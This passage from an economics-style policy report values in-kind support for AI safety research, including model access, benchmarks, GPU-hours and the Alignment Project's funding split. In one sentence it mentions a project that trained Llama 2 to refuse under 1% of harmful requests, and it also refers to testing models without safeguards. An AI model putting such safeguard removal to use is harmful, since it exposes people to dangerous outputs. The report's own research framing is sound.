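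OpenAI also gives credits directly to researchers. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes a programme that offers up to $1,000 for work on topics such as safety and fairness. The credits are the same product that OpenAI offered through NAIRR, so the same price should apply. But no government arranges them, so they don't belong in a total of public support.

### Pricing access that is not for sale

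Models not yet released to the public and versions of models without safeguards have no list price. There are three ways to value access to them.

One way to value access is to add up what it cost the developer. Suppose a government team tests a new model for 20 working days. The developer assigns three engineers to help for half their time, which is 30 days of work, and runs 16 GPUs continuously for the four weeks. At an illustrative $2,000 a day per engineer and $2 per GPU-hour, the staff cost $60,000 and the computing about $21,500, for a total of about $81,500.

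An advantage of this method is that a company could fill in the real numbers. Charnock and colleagues identify staff time and security as the two main obstacles to wider access, so staff time is a real cost. But the method makes a badly organised company look generous. It would also value one week of access at a quarter of the four-week figure, about $20,400. Four weeks are probably worth more than four times as much to the testers, because they would have time to design new tests.

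The count could also value access at the price of the nearest product. If the testers ran the 5,000 agent runs above on an unreleased model, the count could price the tokens at what the developer charged after launch, which would come to $57,500 at the prices used earlier. For access to activations, the nearest product might be the GPU time needed to run an open model of similar size.

That valuation seems reasonable for the part of the access that resembles ordinary use. It leaves out the features that made the access special, such as the missing safeguards or the early date, so it is best treated as a minimum. It also depends heavily on how much the testers ran. If they ran each task only once, the value would fall to $5,750, while the developer's cost for staff and GPUs would hardly change.

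The third option is to describe the access without assigning it a monetary value. This is the best choice for most agreements with government testers, because the most important details can't be expressed in dollars. Charnock and colleagues propose three overall levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A count could record the level and dates of access. An entry might read, "AISI tested one unreleased model from one developer for 20 working days, with grey-box access and a version without safeguards. No outside researchers took part."

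A company that wants credit for more than this can publish its staff hours and computing costs, which the count can then show beside the description. Without those figures, a dollar value would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated it. An entry without a price can't be added to the total but should still be listed beside it, because a reader who saw only the priced items would conclude that $1 million in credits was the larger contribution.

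## Valuing datasets, benchmarks and software

A set of test questions is what economists call a non-rival good, because one team can download it and the next team can still download the whole set. Software is also non-rival, as are most benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed method of scoring. GPU-hours are rival, because hours used by one team are unavailable to any other.

This rules out the method that gave £1.57 an hour for Isambard-AI, because there is no fixed number of uses to divide the cost by. Dividing by the number of users gives a figure that depends mostly on popularity. Suppose four people spend half their time for a year writing prompts that test whether AI models give dangerous advice. At $150,000 per full-time year, their labour costs $300,000, and equipment, overheads and a return on capital add another 80%, bringing the total to $540,000. The cost per team is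 $60,000 if nine teams use the prompts and $600 if 900 teams do, although each team receives the same prompts in both cases.

### Three methods and one free dataset

Cost of production is what the producer spent. The price of a comparable product is what a commercial seller charges for something similar, here an illustrative $20,000 per licence. Value in use is the difference the data make to their users, here an illustrative $2,000 of work saved per team.

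| Method | 9 teams use it | 900 teams use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Price of a comparable product | $180,000 | $18 million |
| Value in use | $18,000 | $1.8 million |

Production cost is the easiest figure to document, and it doesn't change with the number of users. But a set of badly written prompts that nobody learned anything from would cost just as much to produce.

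The $18 million is almost certainly too high, since many of the 900 teams would have done without the data if they had had to pay. Comparable products are also hard to find, because two sets of prompts can be the same size but differ in quality, documentation and what the licence allows.

Value in use is closest to what a researcher cares about, but measuring it requires evidence from users. An average of $2,000 might come from a few teams that built whole projects on the data and hundreds that opened the file once.

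### How national accounts record data

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP and other economic totals. Under the 2008 edition, statisticians counted the cost of arranging data in a database but not the cost of collecting the data. The 2025 edition includes both, according to the October 2024 draft of the Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*.

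The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new edition, defines a data asset as information that someone has produced by observing the world and stored digitally, and can use for economic benefit. A data asset counts as a fixed asset, like a building, if it will be useful in production for more than a year. Most organisations produce their own data and never sell them, so the data are valued at what they cost to produce.

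To estimate that cost for a whole economy, statisticians multiply the number of workers in each relevant occupation by their average wage and by the share of their time spent producing data. They then add a mark-up for other costs and a return on capital. The $540,000 in the example comes from the same steps on a small scale. The estimate covers collecting data and improving their quality, but not analysing them. For a safety benchmark, it would therefore include the cost of writing and labelling the prompts, but not the cost of running models on them and interpreting the answers.

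The Eurostat-IMF task team also recommends valuing free government data at cost, though it accepts that the public may value them at far more. The government remains the owner even when anyone can download a copy. The IMF's *Identifying, Valuing and Reporting Government Data Assets* takes the same approach for government finance statistics, but leaves the question of how to distinguish data assets from ordinary administrative records to further research.

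The United States does not yet count data as an asset in its GDP figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles them, plans to do so from 2028 (BEA 2026). In experimental estimates for the bureau, Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On* (2026) finds that including data raises average growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year.

The task team suggests that countries without better information assume data assets last five years on average. That may be too long for a public safety benchmark. Once the questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in developers' training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the test before. A benchmark can therefore become less useful over time, even though copying it uses nothing up. Keeping it useful means writing new questions, and the SNA counts that spending as further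 investment.

Double counting is also a risk, because the same salaries can easily be included in the value of two assets. Data collection can count as R&D if it is done mainly for a research project, but not if it is routine. If a university team produced a benchmark with a research grant, its cost is therefore probably already in the R&D figures and in any list of grants.

A similar problem arises with models and their training data, which the SNA normally records separately because the data may have other uses. NAIRR offers researchers both the Allen Institute for AI's open models and Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. Anyone who valued both at cost would have to exclude the cost of assembling Dolma from the figure for the models to avoid counting it twice.

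### What was already public

Anyone counting support has to establish whether a scheme gave researchers anything they didn't already have. The simplest test is to compare what researchers could do with a resource just before and just after the scheme offered it.

Sometimes public support for a dataset consists only of a new link to it. NSF's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot seeks datasets to facilitate AI education*, a call that closed in February 2025, asked for suggestions of datasets suitable for teaching and training. The NAIRR website would link to accepted datasets, with a disclaimer that NSF had not validated or endorsed them. A link can help a newcomer find good data, but adding it takes a few hours of staff time.

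The form that came with the call would be very useful for a count. It had questions about how many people already used the dataset (in bands from 1–9 to 10,000 or more), what restrictions applied, and who had funded it in the past. The answers would show how much of a dataset's use and funding came before NAIRR. NSF said it might share the information publicly.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, offers NAIRR users open-source tools for checking autonomous systems and for making AI robust against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. NSF's list doesn't name the tools, but the robustness part closely matches a DARPA programme called GARD. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes what GARD produced:

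- Armory, a virtual testbed for running repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset of printed patterns that can fool image-recognition systems
- training materials for people who want to evaluate defences.

DARPA (2021) announced a public repository of this work in December 2021, two years before the NAIRR pilot began. If these are the tools on NSF's list, NAIRR added little beyond publicity.

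Even DARPA did not produce all of the toolbox, which began as an open-source library at IBM. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's director, Draper, said that the programme "made it better". IBM had moved the toolbox to a branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, in July 2020. The toolbox now has 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. Attributing its full production cost to each of IBM, DARPA and NAIRR would count the same code three times.

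IBM's entry on NSF's list covers datasets and benchmarks on AI safety and trust, and others for chemistry, materials and geography. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, describes IBM's part in NAIRR as open-source tools and models. Applicants have to explain how they would use at least one of them. The AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Evaluations Initiative* mentions two IBM products, Risk Atlas and Granite Guardian, as existing safety evaluation work. They may be part of what IBM offered to NAIRR, but neither the alliance nor NSF says so.

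If IBM's safety datasets were already open, its new contribution is the expertise and assistance it promised researchers. That can be valued as staff time, like the work of the specialists who help NAIRR projects in Pittsburgh. If IBM opened a dataset specially for NAIRR, the cost of preparing it should also be counted. Including that cost could easily raise the entry from a few thousand dollars to several hundred thousand.

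The contribution from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, is more mixed. It includes MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, which is useful but not about safety. MLCommons also offered NAIRR a platform for testing AI systems. This may be the planned community platform described in MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, which would let people register safety tests, combine them into benchmarks, run them on AI systems and compare the scores.

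A platform provides more than a download does, because somebody has to keep it running and each test uses computing time. If MLCommons pays for that time, it can be priced like any other computing. MLCommons also offered to host some of the open datasets that NAIRR users create. Hosting is a new service for the scheme, and its cost should be easy to find.

In Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons*, Google says that it and other companies are helping to fund a testing platform. Google is also giving MLCommons an internal dataset on bias in several languages and some already public tests for stereotypes. The dataset gives outsiders something new, while the tests mainly save MLCommons from having to find them. Neither gift counts as public support, because no government arranged it.

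### Farm and weather data

The same scheme supplies data that have nothing to do with AI safety. The Department of Agriculture promised NAIRR the 2022 Census of Agriculture, which NSF listed as "forthcoming". The data were new, but the department was collecting them for farm policy and would have published them anyway. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is supplying data through its existing open data programme.

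Valued at production cost, the farm and weather datasets could be among the largest contributions to NAIRR, since surveying a whole country's farms or running a network of weather instruments costs far more than writing test prompts. However, the safety share is zero for almost any project that uses them. An exception might be a team that uses weather records to test whether a forecasting model fails without warning, but even then NAIRR would have added only a more convenient copy of the records.

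The word "safety" in an entry doesn't reliably indicate AI safety research either. The Food and Drug Administration offers test methods and datasets for judging the safety and effectiveness of AI in medical devices. Some of that work, such as checking whether a model is reliable on unfamiliar patients, overlaps with AI safety research, but much of it is ordinary product testing.

### The case for counting only the added cost

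For data and software that already existed, the most defensible entry is only what the scheme spent on preparing the material, hosting it securely and helping people use it. Suppose the $540,000 set of prompts was already public, and a scheme spends $12,000 converting it to a standard format, $3,000 a year on hosting and $5,000 a year on answering questions. The entry for the first year is $20,000.

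If three schemes listed the prompts and each recorded the production cost, together they would report $1.62 million for work that cost $540,000. A scheme could also inflate its total by linking to more datasets. As part of its NAIRR contribution, Amazon Web Services publicises a registry of more than 500 open datasets. If 500 of them were valued at $540,000 each, they would total $270 million, nearly five times the sum of all NAIRR contributions stated in dollars.

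Safety projects are charged a share of the full cost of a supercomputer but not of a dataset, even though both existed before the project began. This is because a project uses up computing time that others could have used, while downloading a dataset doesn't reduce anyone else's access to it.

When a scheme pays for an entirely new dataset, the added cost is the full cost of producing it. A count should include that cost once, unless it already includes a grant that paid for the dataset. The same applies to data services. In July 2026, NSF announced a five-year, $24.5 million award for the National Data Platform, which will help researchers find and analyse data across the country (Bruch, 2026, *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award*). Like the grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, this award is cash, so a count shouldn't also add the staff time it pays for as in-kind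 support.

### Data that researchers can't get elsewhere

One objection is that added cost undervalues rare data. A government might persuade a company to share its records of thousands of real attempts to misuse its chatbot, and removing personal details might cost $20,000. No university could recreate the records at any price, yet they would have the same value in the count as the reformatted prompts.

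NAIRR has cases of this kind, mostly in medicine. Its secure branch works with health data that researchers can use only under controlled conditions. With OpenMined's tools, researchers can also test an AI system on a private evaluation dataset without exposing the questions. For safety research, this could be worth much more than another public benchmark, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

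Valuing the chatbot company's records at their cost of production instead wouldn't solve the problem, because they are a by-product of running its service and may have cost almost nothing to produce. The SNA excludes by-product data that bring their owner no direct economic benefit. Using the price of something comparable doesn't work either when nothing comparable is for sale.

The objection is correct that such data is important, but that doesn't justify adding an invented price to a total of support. If another team could realistically collect equivalent data, the estimated cost of doing so can go beside the entry, outside the total. If not, it is more honest to describe the data than to price it. The description of the chatbot records might be, "The added cost was $20,000. No other source of these records exists. Four outside teams had access for 12 months."

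## What the support is worth to the researchers who receive it

A safety team might be just as happy with £50,000 in cash as with computing time that would cost £100,000 to rent. An award's recipient value is the amount of cash the team would consider as good as the support in kind, so here it is £50,000.

Economists have long used this idea to study welfare programmes. Smeeding (1984), in *Approaches to Measuring and Valuing In-Kind Subsidies*, estimated that American public housing in 1979 was worth 65% of its market value to the households that lived in it. For the medical programmes Medicare and Medicaid, the figure was 37% overall, ranging from 23% for the poorest tenth of households to 56% for the richest, who would have spent more on medical care anyway.

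Computing time loses value for similar reasons. It can't pay a salary, which matters more when grants are scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the share of proposals NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. A team that can't pay anyone to run its experiments has little use for free GPU-hours. The hours also expire, often after three months on AIRR, so a team whose code isn't ready can't save them.

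The machine may also be awkward to use. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a prediction contest in which three teams used a secure supercomputing service because their methods needed GPUs. One team never produced a valid entry, mainly because of complications with the service. The service had no internet access, and users needed approval to transfer code and results and extra configuration to run several GPUs at once. Most research supercomputers are less restrictive, but a team may still need weeks to adapt its code to an unfamiliar machine.

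### A worked example

Suppose a team plans to spend £20,000 renting 10,000 GPU-hours at £2 an hour. It then wins 50,000 GPU-hours on a public machine. Those hours have a market value of £100,000.

The first 10,000 hours are worth £20,000 to the team because they replace its own spending, and it can now use that money for something else. If its grant rules require it to return unspent computing money, the saving goes to the funder instead. The team uses the other 40,000 hours for experiments it would not have run at £2 an hour. Those hours are worth something to the team, but less than their market value of £80,000.

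Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, faced the same problem with boxes of food that the Mexican government gave to poor households. A box was worth 206 pesos at village prices. Households would have bought 116 pesos' worth of the food anyway. They ate another 35 pesos' worth and presumably resold the remaining 55. The economists assumed that households valued these extra 90 pesos' worth of food at only a third of the market price, or 30 pesos. On that assumption, the box was worth 146 pesos to a household, or 71% of its market value.

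With the same discount, the team's extra hours are worth £26,700 and the whole award is worth £46,700. But the discount is an assumption even for food, and nobody has measured it for GPU-hours.

Another approach is to suppose that the team runs its most useful experiments first. If the value of one more hour falls steadily from £2 at the 10,000th hour to nothing at the 50,000th, the extra hours are worth £1 each on average, or £40,000 in total.

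| Assumption about the 40,000 extra hours | Value of the extra hours | Recipient value of the award | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | £0 | £20,000 | 20% |
| Worth a third of the market price | £26,700 | £46,700 | 47% |
| Value falls steadily to zero | £40,000 | £60,000 | 60% |
| Worth the full market price | £80,000 | £100,000 | 100% |

Smeeding's method would give £20,000. It sets the recipient value at what similar people without the subsidy normally spend on the item, up to the market value. Browning (1991), in *Valuation of In-Kind Transfers and the Measurement of Poverty*, argues that this substantially underestimates the true figure. In the example, Smeeding's method gives no value to four-fifths of the hours, so £20,000 is best treated as a minimum.

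A small award can be worth its full market price to a team that would value a large one at half its market price. Gadenne and Singhal (2024), in *The Form of Transfers*, explain that support in kind is as good as cash if the recipient, given the cash, would have bought at least that much of the same thing. They cite studies in which this was true of subsidised rice for 93% of Indian households and 97% of Indonesian ones. It would also be true of a Gateway award for the team in the example, since 10,000 hours at £2 is exactly what it planned to buy.

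The cost of the staff time needed to use the machine has to be subtracted from these figures. If a researcher who costs £5,000 a month spends a month adapting the team's code, the Gateway award is worth £15,000 instead of £20,000.

A government may still have good reason to give computing instead of cash, because the public benefits from the findings of the extra experiments and the government may therefore want them more than the team does. At £1.57 an hour, the 50,000 hours cost about £78,600 to provide, which is £31,900 more than the £46,700 they might be worth to the team. Smeeding treats most of a gap like this as a benefit to taxpayers, but this assumes that the programme is worth at least what it costs. Recipient value helps compare an award with a grant from the team's point of view, but it doesn't measure how much the research improves safety.

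### When hours are worth more than they cost

Recipient value doesn't normally exceed market value, because a team with that much cash could buy the hours. But it can easily exceed the cost to the giver. If the team needs all 50,000 hours, it might value them at the full £100,000, even though they cost the public £78,600, or at most £11,500 if only the electricity counts.

This is most likely for experiments that only work at a large scale. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimated how long it would take to train various models on the hardware academics have. Pythia-6.9B, an open language model that is small by current standards, would take 170 days on four of Nvidia's A100 chips. On eight of the newer H100s, it would take 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours. A Gateway award on Isambard-AI should cover one such run. An award of half that many hours would leave the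 team with a half-trained model. The value of the hours therefore doesn't always decline smoothly, as it does in the example, and can jump when there are enough to finish an experiment.

Support can also be worth more to researchers than its market value when they can't get cash instead, or when no seller has enough connected GPUs. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) quotes Joey Hejna, a doctoral student on a project that teaches robots from human feedback: "This project would not be possible without access to the GPU hours". If that is literally true, the hours were worth as much to the team as the whole project, less its other costs. But people who have just received free computing tend to speak well of it, and the remark doesn't show how large a cash grant would have served the same purpose.

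Unlike money, GPU-hours also hold their value when prices rise. Gadenne and Singhal make the same point about food. If GPU rental prices double, an award of 10,000 hours still runs the same experiments, while £20,000 in cloud credits pays for half as many. If rental prices fall, the credits are better to have.

### How much computing academics have

The survey in *$100K or 100 Days*, from April 2024, is still the usual source on academics' access to GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues got answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, but 41% could not run a job across several computers in their cluster, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs.

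The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may have attracted people with complaints. It is also old for this field, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026, which suggests that nobody has produced a good replacement.

The 85% figure shows a weakness in estimating recipient value from normal spending. If a researcher has no cloud budget, an award replaces no cloud spending, so the method would value it at zero even if the researcher badly needs it. Many of these researchers instead use their university's own machines, which are often cheaper. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one on Amazon's cloud for five years. If an award saves a team from buying its own machine, the commercial cloud price overstates the saving.

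More recent work points to similar amounts of computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted at leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. Papers on security, probably the nearest category to safety, used somewhat less computing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

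The study can't show that four GPUs are enough. Accepted papers don't include the experiments that researchers abandoned because they lacked computing. Only about a sixth of the papers gave a number of GPUs, and when the team checked 140 papers with their authors, 46% had used more than they reported.

Researchers' need for computing also varies greatly. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) found in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* that about 10% of the people who ran jobs on America's shared research computers used about 90% of the computing, and that GPUs' share of use had tripled in three years. A few teams could probably use almost any amount, while most need little, so an average value per hour of computing would be wrong for both groups.

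The clearest sign of unmet demand in NAIRR comes from its first round, in May 2024, when only 35 of about 50 well-reviewed projects received resources. "There is so much need," NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said at a White House event, according to FedScoop. But the computing hours were free, so the shortfall shows only that applicants thought them worth a three-page request. Some of the 50 might have wanted far fewer hours if they had had to pay £2 for each.

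### Whether safety researchers lack computing or people

The Center for AI Safety runs its free cluster because researchers lack computing power. In September 2025 the cluster was accepting new outside applicants only if they had a safety grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. This restriction may reflect scarcity or just the terms of the cluster's funding.

Some important safety research is very cheap, however. One project the center supported spent a few hundred dollars on computing to train Meta's Llama 2 to refuse less than 1% of harmful requests. A team doing that kind of work would get little from 50,000 GPU-hours, but one studying how poisoned training data affects a model might need all of them because it has to train the model repeatedly.

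Several sources suggest that talent is scarcer than compute. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers in all fields, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that compute was not their main constraint, and that more of them considered talent important to a project's success than compute. MATS, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations are held back by a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Junior candidates are plentiful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

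MATS has an interest in finding that talent matters. Its interviewees also mostly represent organisations that hire, which may have better access to computing than university groups. But if MATS is right, many teams would rather have funding for a supervisor's salary than GPU-hours of the same value.

Some safety research hardly needs GPUs. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) covers the obstacles that experts in AI safety and ethics face in research with human participants. Lack of time ranked first, followed by funding and access to participants. Free computing would barely help with any of these. Model access can also be a bottleneck, as it was for the outside testers who had only a week with new Claude models.

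None of these studies asked safety researchers how much cash they would accept in place of an award. A scheme could find out by asking successful applicants to choose between the hours they were awarded and each of several cash amounts, then drawing one of the choices at random for a few of them and honouring it. Applicants would have a reason to answer honestly, and the scheme would pay for only a handful of cash grants.

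### What tied foreign aid suggests

Foreign aid is a rough comparison for which measurements exist. Aid is "tied" when the recipient must spend it on goods or services from the donor country or a short list of countries. The OECD estimates that tying can raise the cost of a project by as much as 15% to 30%. At those prices, £100 of tied aid buys what £77 to £87 would buy on the open market. Oxfam America cites studies estimating that American food aid costs 50% more than buying the food locally, which would make £100 of it worth about £67.

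The comparison with tied aid works best for company credits. A researcher can spend Microsoft's credits only on Microsoft's cloud. If $100 of credits buys GPU time that another company sells for $77, the credits are worth at most $77 to a researcher who could use either. Removing the formal restriction may not be enough to change where the money is spent. According to *Strings still attached*, 52% of the contracts under officially untied aid still went to suppliers in the donor's own country. People running a scheme that lets researchers choose their cloud provider should therefore check where the researchers spend the credits.

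The comparison with tied aid works much less well for public supercomputers. The aid estimates measure how much recipients overpay for something they wanted, but an hour on Isambard-AI probably costs less than a commercial one. The loss in the worked example arises because the team receives more computing than it would have bought. Eurodad's *Unravelling Tied Aid* notes that tied goods often suit local needs less well, which is a closer equivalent, but price comparisons don't capture that. Applying the OECD's percentages to the £100,000 award would give £77,000 to £87,000, but there is no good reason to prefer that range to the £46,700 or £60,000 in the table.

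Critics of tied aid compare it with the same money given without conditions. That comparison applies to compute only before a government builds the supercomputer, because afterwards it can't turn the hours back into cash. Before Isambard-AI existed, the team would have been better off with a grant of £78,600 than with hours it values at £46,700. Now that the machine is running, those hours cost at most £11,500 in extra electricity, so giving them to the team makes sense unless another project would make better use of them.

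## Deciding who gave the support and avoiding double counting

The Alignment Project, a UK-led international fund for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, offers its researchers cloud credits donated by Amazon. Analysts could attribute those credits to Amazon, to the UK, or partly to each, but recording their full value under both would count them twice. An attribution rule prevents this by assigning each contribution to one supporter or dividing it among several in fixed shares.

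### Three rules and three kinds of support

The payer rule credits whoever bore the cost. Ordinary spending statistics use the same rule, and accounts can usually prove who paid. But a government that persuades a company to give support is credited only with the salaries of the officials who did the persuading.

The arranger rule credits whoever arranged for the researcher to get the resource. This recognises the officials' work but values it at the price of the whole gift. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the institute (AISI) spent an hour on each application and five working days on each shortlisted one, the work would take about 610 days and cost £305,000 at an illustrative £500 a day. The arranger rule would credit AISI with more than £10 million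 of company money for that work.

A split uses a formula to divide the credit between both sides, so the shares still add up to the whole. The fractions are hard to choose. There is no better evidence for an even split than for 80% and 20%, though an even split is easy to remember.

The table applies the rules to a Gateway award at its cost-based value and to two illustrative sums of cloud time.

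| Support | Payer rule | Arranger rule | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, worth £15,700 | DSIT | UKRI | £7,850 each |
| £50,000 of donated Amazon credits that AISI distributes | Amazon | AISI | £25,000 each |
| £50,000 of Amazon cloud time that a team buys with an AISI grant | AISI | AISI | AISI |

For the public machine, the choice of rule matters only when comparing one British agency with another, because the taxpayer provides the full £15,700 in every column. Several governments share the cost of a machine like JUPITER in Germany, so applying the payer rule there requires knowing each government's share.

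Amazon is selling a service, so it gets no credit for the cloud time bought with a grant, even if the university gets the discount that any large customer would get. The £50,000 is already part of the grant, so it doesn't belong in a list of in-kind support.

The rules disagree about whether the support is public or private only for the donated credits. The payer rule seems best for the main total, because it doesn't require guessing what Amazon would have done without the government. The credits can then go on a separate line for brokered support, with the names of both the company and the government body.

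### Whose money is in the Alignment Project

The project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. The Government of Canada (2025) put the total at £15.9 million (C$29 million) and its own contribution at C$1 million, or about £550,000 at the same exchange rate.

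By February 2026 the total was over £27 million, for 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* credits £5.6 million of this to OpenAI but gives no amount for Microsoft or the other new partners. AISI put the increase at £12 million, so about £6.4 million came from other sources whose individual shares are unknown.

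The government didn't say in either announcement whether the totals include Amazon's credits, and the other evidence is mixed. Two accounts imply that the credits are included. Canada described the £15.9 million as an investment by a coalition that includes Amazon, and credits are the only contribution from Amazon mentioned in the British announcement. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes a £15 million effort made up of grants, venture capital, and computing from Amazon and Anthropic.

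The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave applicants a different impression. Its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said that £15 million was available to distribute to winning proposals, and mentioned "a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers" in a separate answer. The UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, also presents funding and computing as separate benefits. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million from the enlarged fund, with computing as an optional extra.

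The answers given to applicants are probably the best evidence, since applicants used them to decide how much money to ask for. So the credits were most likely additional to the £15 million at launch. The £27 million figure from February is less clear, because AISI called it "total support" in one paragraph and "total funding" in another, so showing both possibilities is safer.

| | Amazon's credits are extra | All £5 million is in the total |
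|---|---|---|
| Total without Amazon's credits | £27 million | £22 million |
| Total with Amazon's credits | £32 million | £27 million |
| Most that could be UK public money | £21 million | £16 million |

The last row subtracts the contributions from OpenAI and Canada, and Amazon's where the total includes it. The real British share must be lower, because Schmidt Sciences and several other private backers gave unknown amounts. If all of the £12 million added in February came from outside the British government, as the announcements imply but don't state, the British share is at most about £15 million, or £10 million if the total includes Amazon's credits.

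No minimum British share has been published, but the share is above zero because AISI funds some projects directly. When applicants asked who was ultimately paying, AISI answered that it was a coalition of partners, led by an institute that DSIT funds. The coalition also includes UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Calling the project a British fund of £27 million applies the arranger rule.

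Some of the money may not be a gift. The UK AI Security Institute lists venture capital among the project's backers, and companies that apply can receive investment in exchange for shares. The investors hope to get that money back with a profit, so any such investments in the £27 million should not be added to grants.

It is also unclear how much researchers have received. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the project was distributing "up to" £27 million, while the February announcement had said "over" £27 million was available. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that over £27 million had gone to more than 60 projects in the first round. That figure is the amount awarded. AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears and recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, so much of the money was probably still unspent.

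Later rounds have apparently added no further support. AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but in August applications were closed and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to run other academic grant schemes.

The government was clearer about a newer scheme, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a combined figure of up to £300 million for government funding and company commitments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, divides this into £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

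Under the payer rule, the government therefore provides a third of the headline sum. But if the companies' contribution costs them only 20% of its stated value (the illustrative rate used earlier for API credits), their cost is £40 million and the government's share rises to 71%. Because the share depends on both the attribution rule and the pricing method, the two have to be chosen together.

### How the OECD credits governments with private money

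The OECD faces a similar problem in development finance. Governments use public loans and guarantees to draw private investors into projects in poorer countries, and every public agency involved wants to claim credit for the private money. The OECD records this money as "private finance mobilised", separately from aid, and divides it among the agencies by rules that depend on the type of deal.

When an agency guarantees a loan by promising to cover a private lender's losses, it gets credit for the full value of the loan, even if it never has to pay anything. For a syndicated loan, which several lenders make together, the official body that arranged the deal gets credit for half of the private money. All the official lenders, including the arranger, share credit for the other half in proportion to what they lent.

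Suppose development bank A arranges a $100 million loan. It lends $20 million, public bank B lends $30 million, and private banks lend $50 million.

- A gets $25 million of credit for arranging the loan, plus 40% of the other $25 million, for a total of $35 million.
- B gets the remaining 60%, or $15 million.

Together they have mobilised exactly the $50 million that the private banks lent. A can report that it lent $20 million and mobilised $35 million, but it can't claim to have given $55 million.

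The syndicated-loan rule suits the Alignment Project fairly well, since AISI arranges the deal and several governments contribute. It can also produce a useful estimate when the British share is unknown. Suppose British bodies contributed £10 million and other governments £1 million. Of OpenAI's £5.6 million, the rule would credit the UK with £2.8 million as the arranger and ten-elevenths of the rest, for a total of about £5.3 million. If British bodies contributed £2 million and other governments still contributed £1 million, the UK's total would be about £4.7 million.

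The rule also keeps governments from claiming each other's money. Canada's C$1 million is public, so Britain can't count it as private finance mobilised.

But the analogy is limited. A public guarantee reduces the risk of a loan, which is a good reason to think the private lender would otherwise have stayed away, whereas OpenAI might have funded alignment research without AISI. OpenAI says it chose the project partly because AISI already had a selection process and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. This suggests that AISI influenced where the money went, but doesn't show that it increased the amount.

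OpenAI also says that its grant doesn't affect the selection process and only lets the project fund more of the proposals already reviewed. This makes it reasonable to credit AISI with choosing the research. But counting the £5.6 million as British public spending would still be misleading, so a count that uses the OECD's method should also keep the OECD's separate line.

### Credit for research results

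The results of research are much harder to attribute than the support that went into it. Snapp-Childs and colleagues tried to attribute results to XSEDE, the American computing programme, by estimating the value of the papers, patents, trained students and other benefits that its users produced between September 2016 and August 2022. XSEDE and the machines it allocated cost the federal government $308.5 million over those six years.

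Snapp-Childs and colleagues conservatively estimate that the results were worth $3.7 billion. XSEDE was solely responsible for only about $73 million of that, mostly the value of students' training. It shared the credit for the rest with the researchers, their universities and other funders. Snapp-Childs and colleagues define XSEDE's share as the value that would not have existed without it, and conclude that this cannot be calculated directly.

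So they work backwards, and ask what share XSEDE would need for the results to be worth at least what it cost:

minimum share = (cost − value due to XSEDE alone) / value shared with others

With the cautious figures, this share of the credit is ($308.5 million − $73 million) / $3.6 billion, or about 6.5%. With the highest estimate of $22.7 billion in results, it is about 1%. The reader then has to judge whether XSEDE plausibly deserves that much credit.

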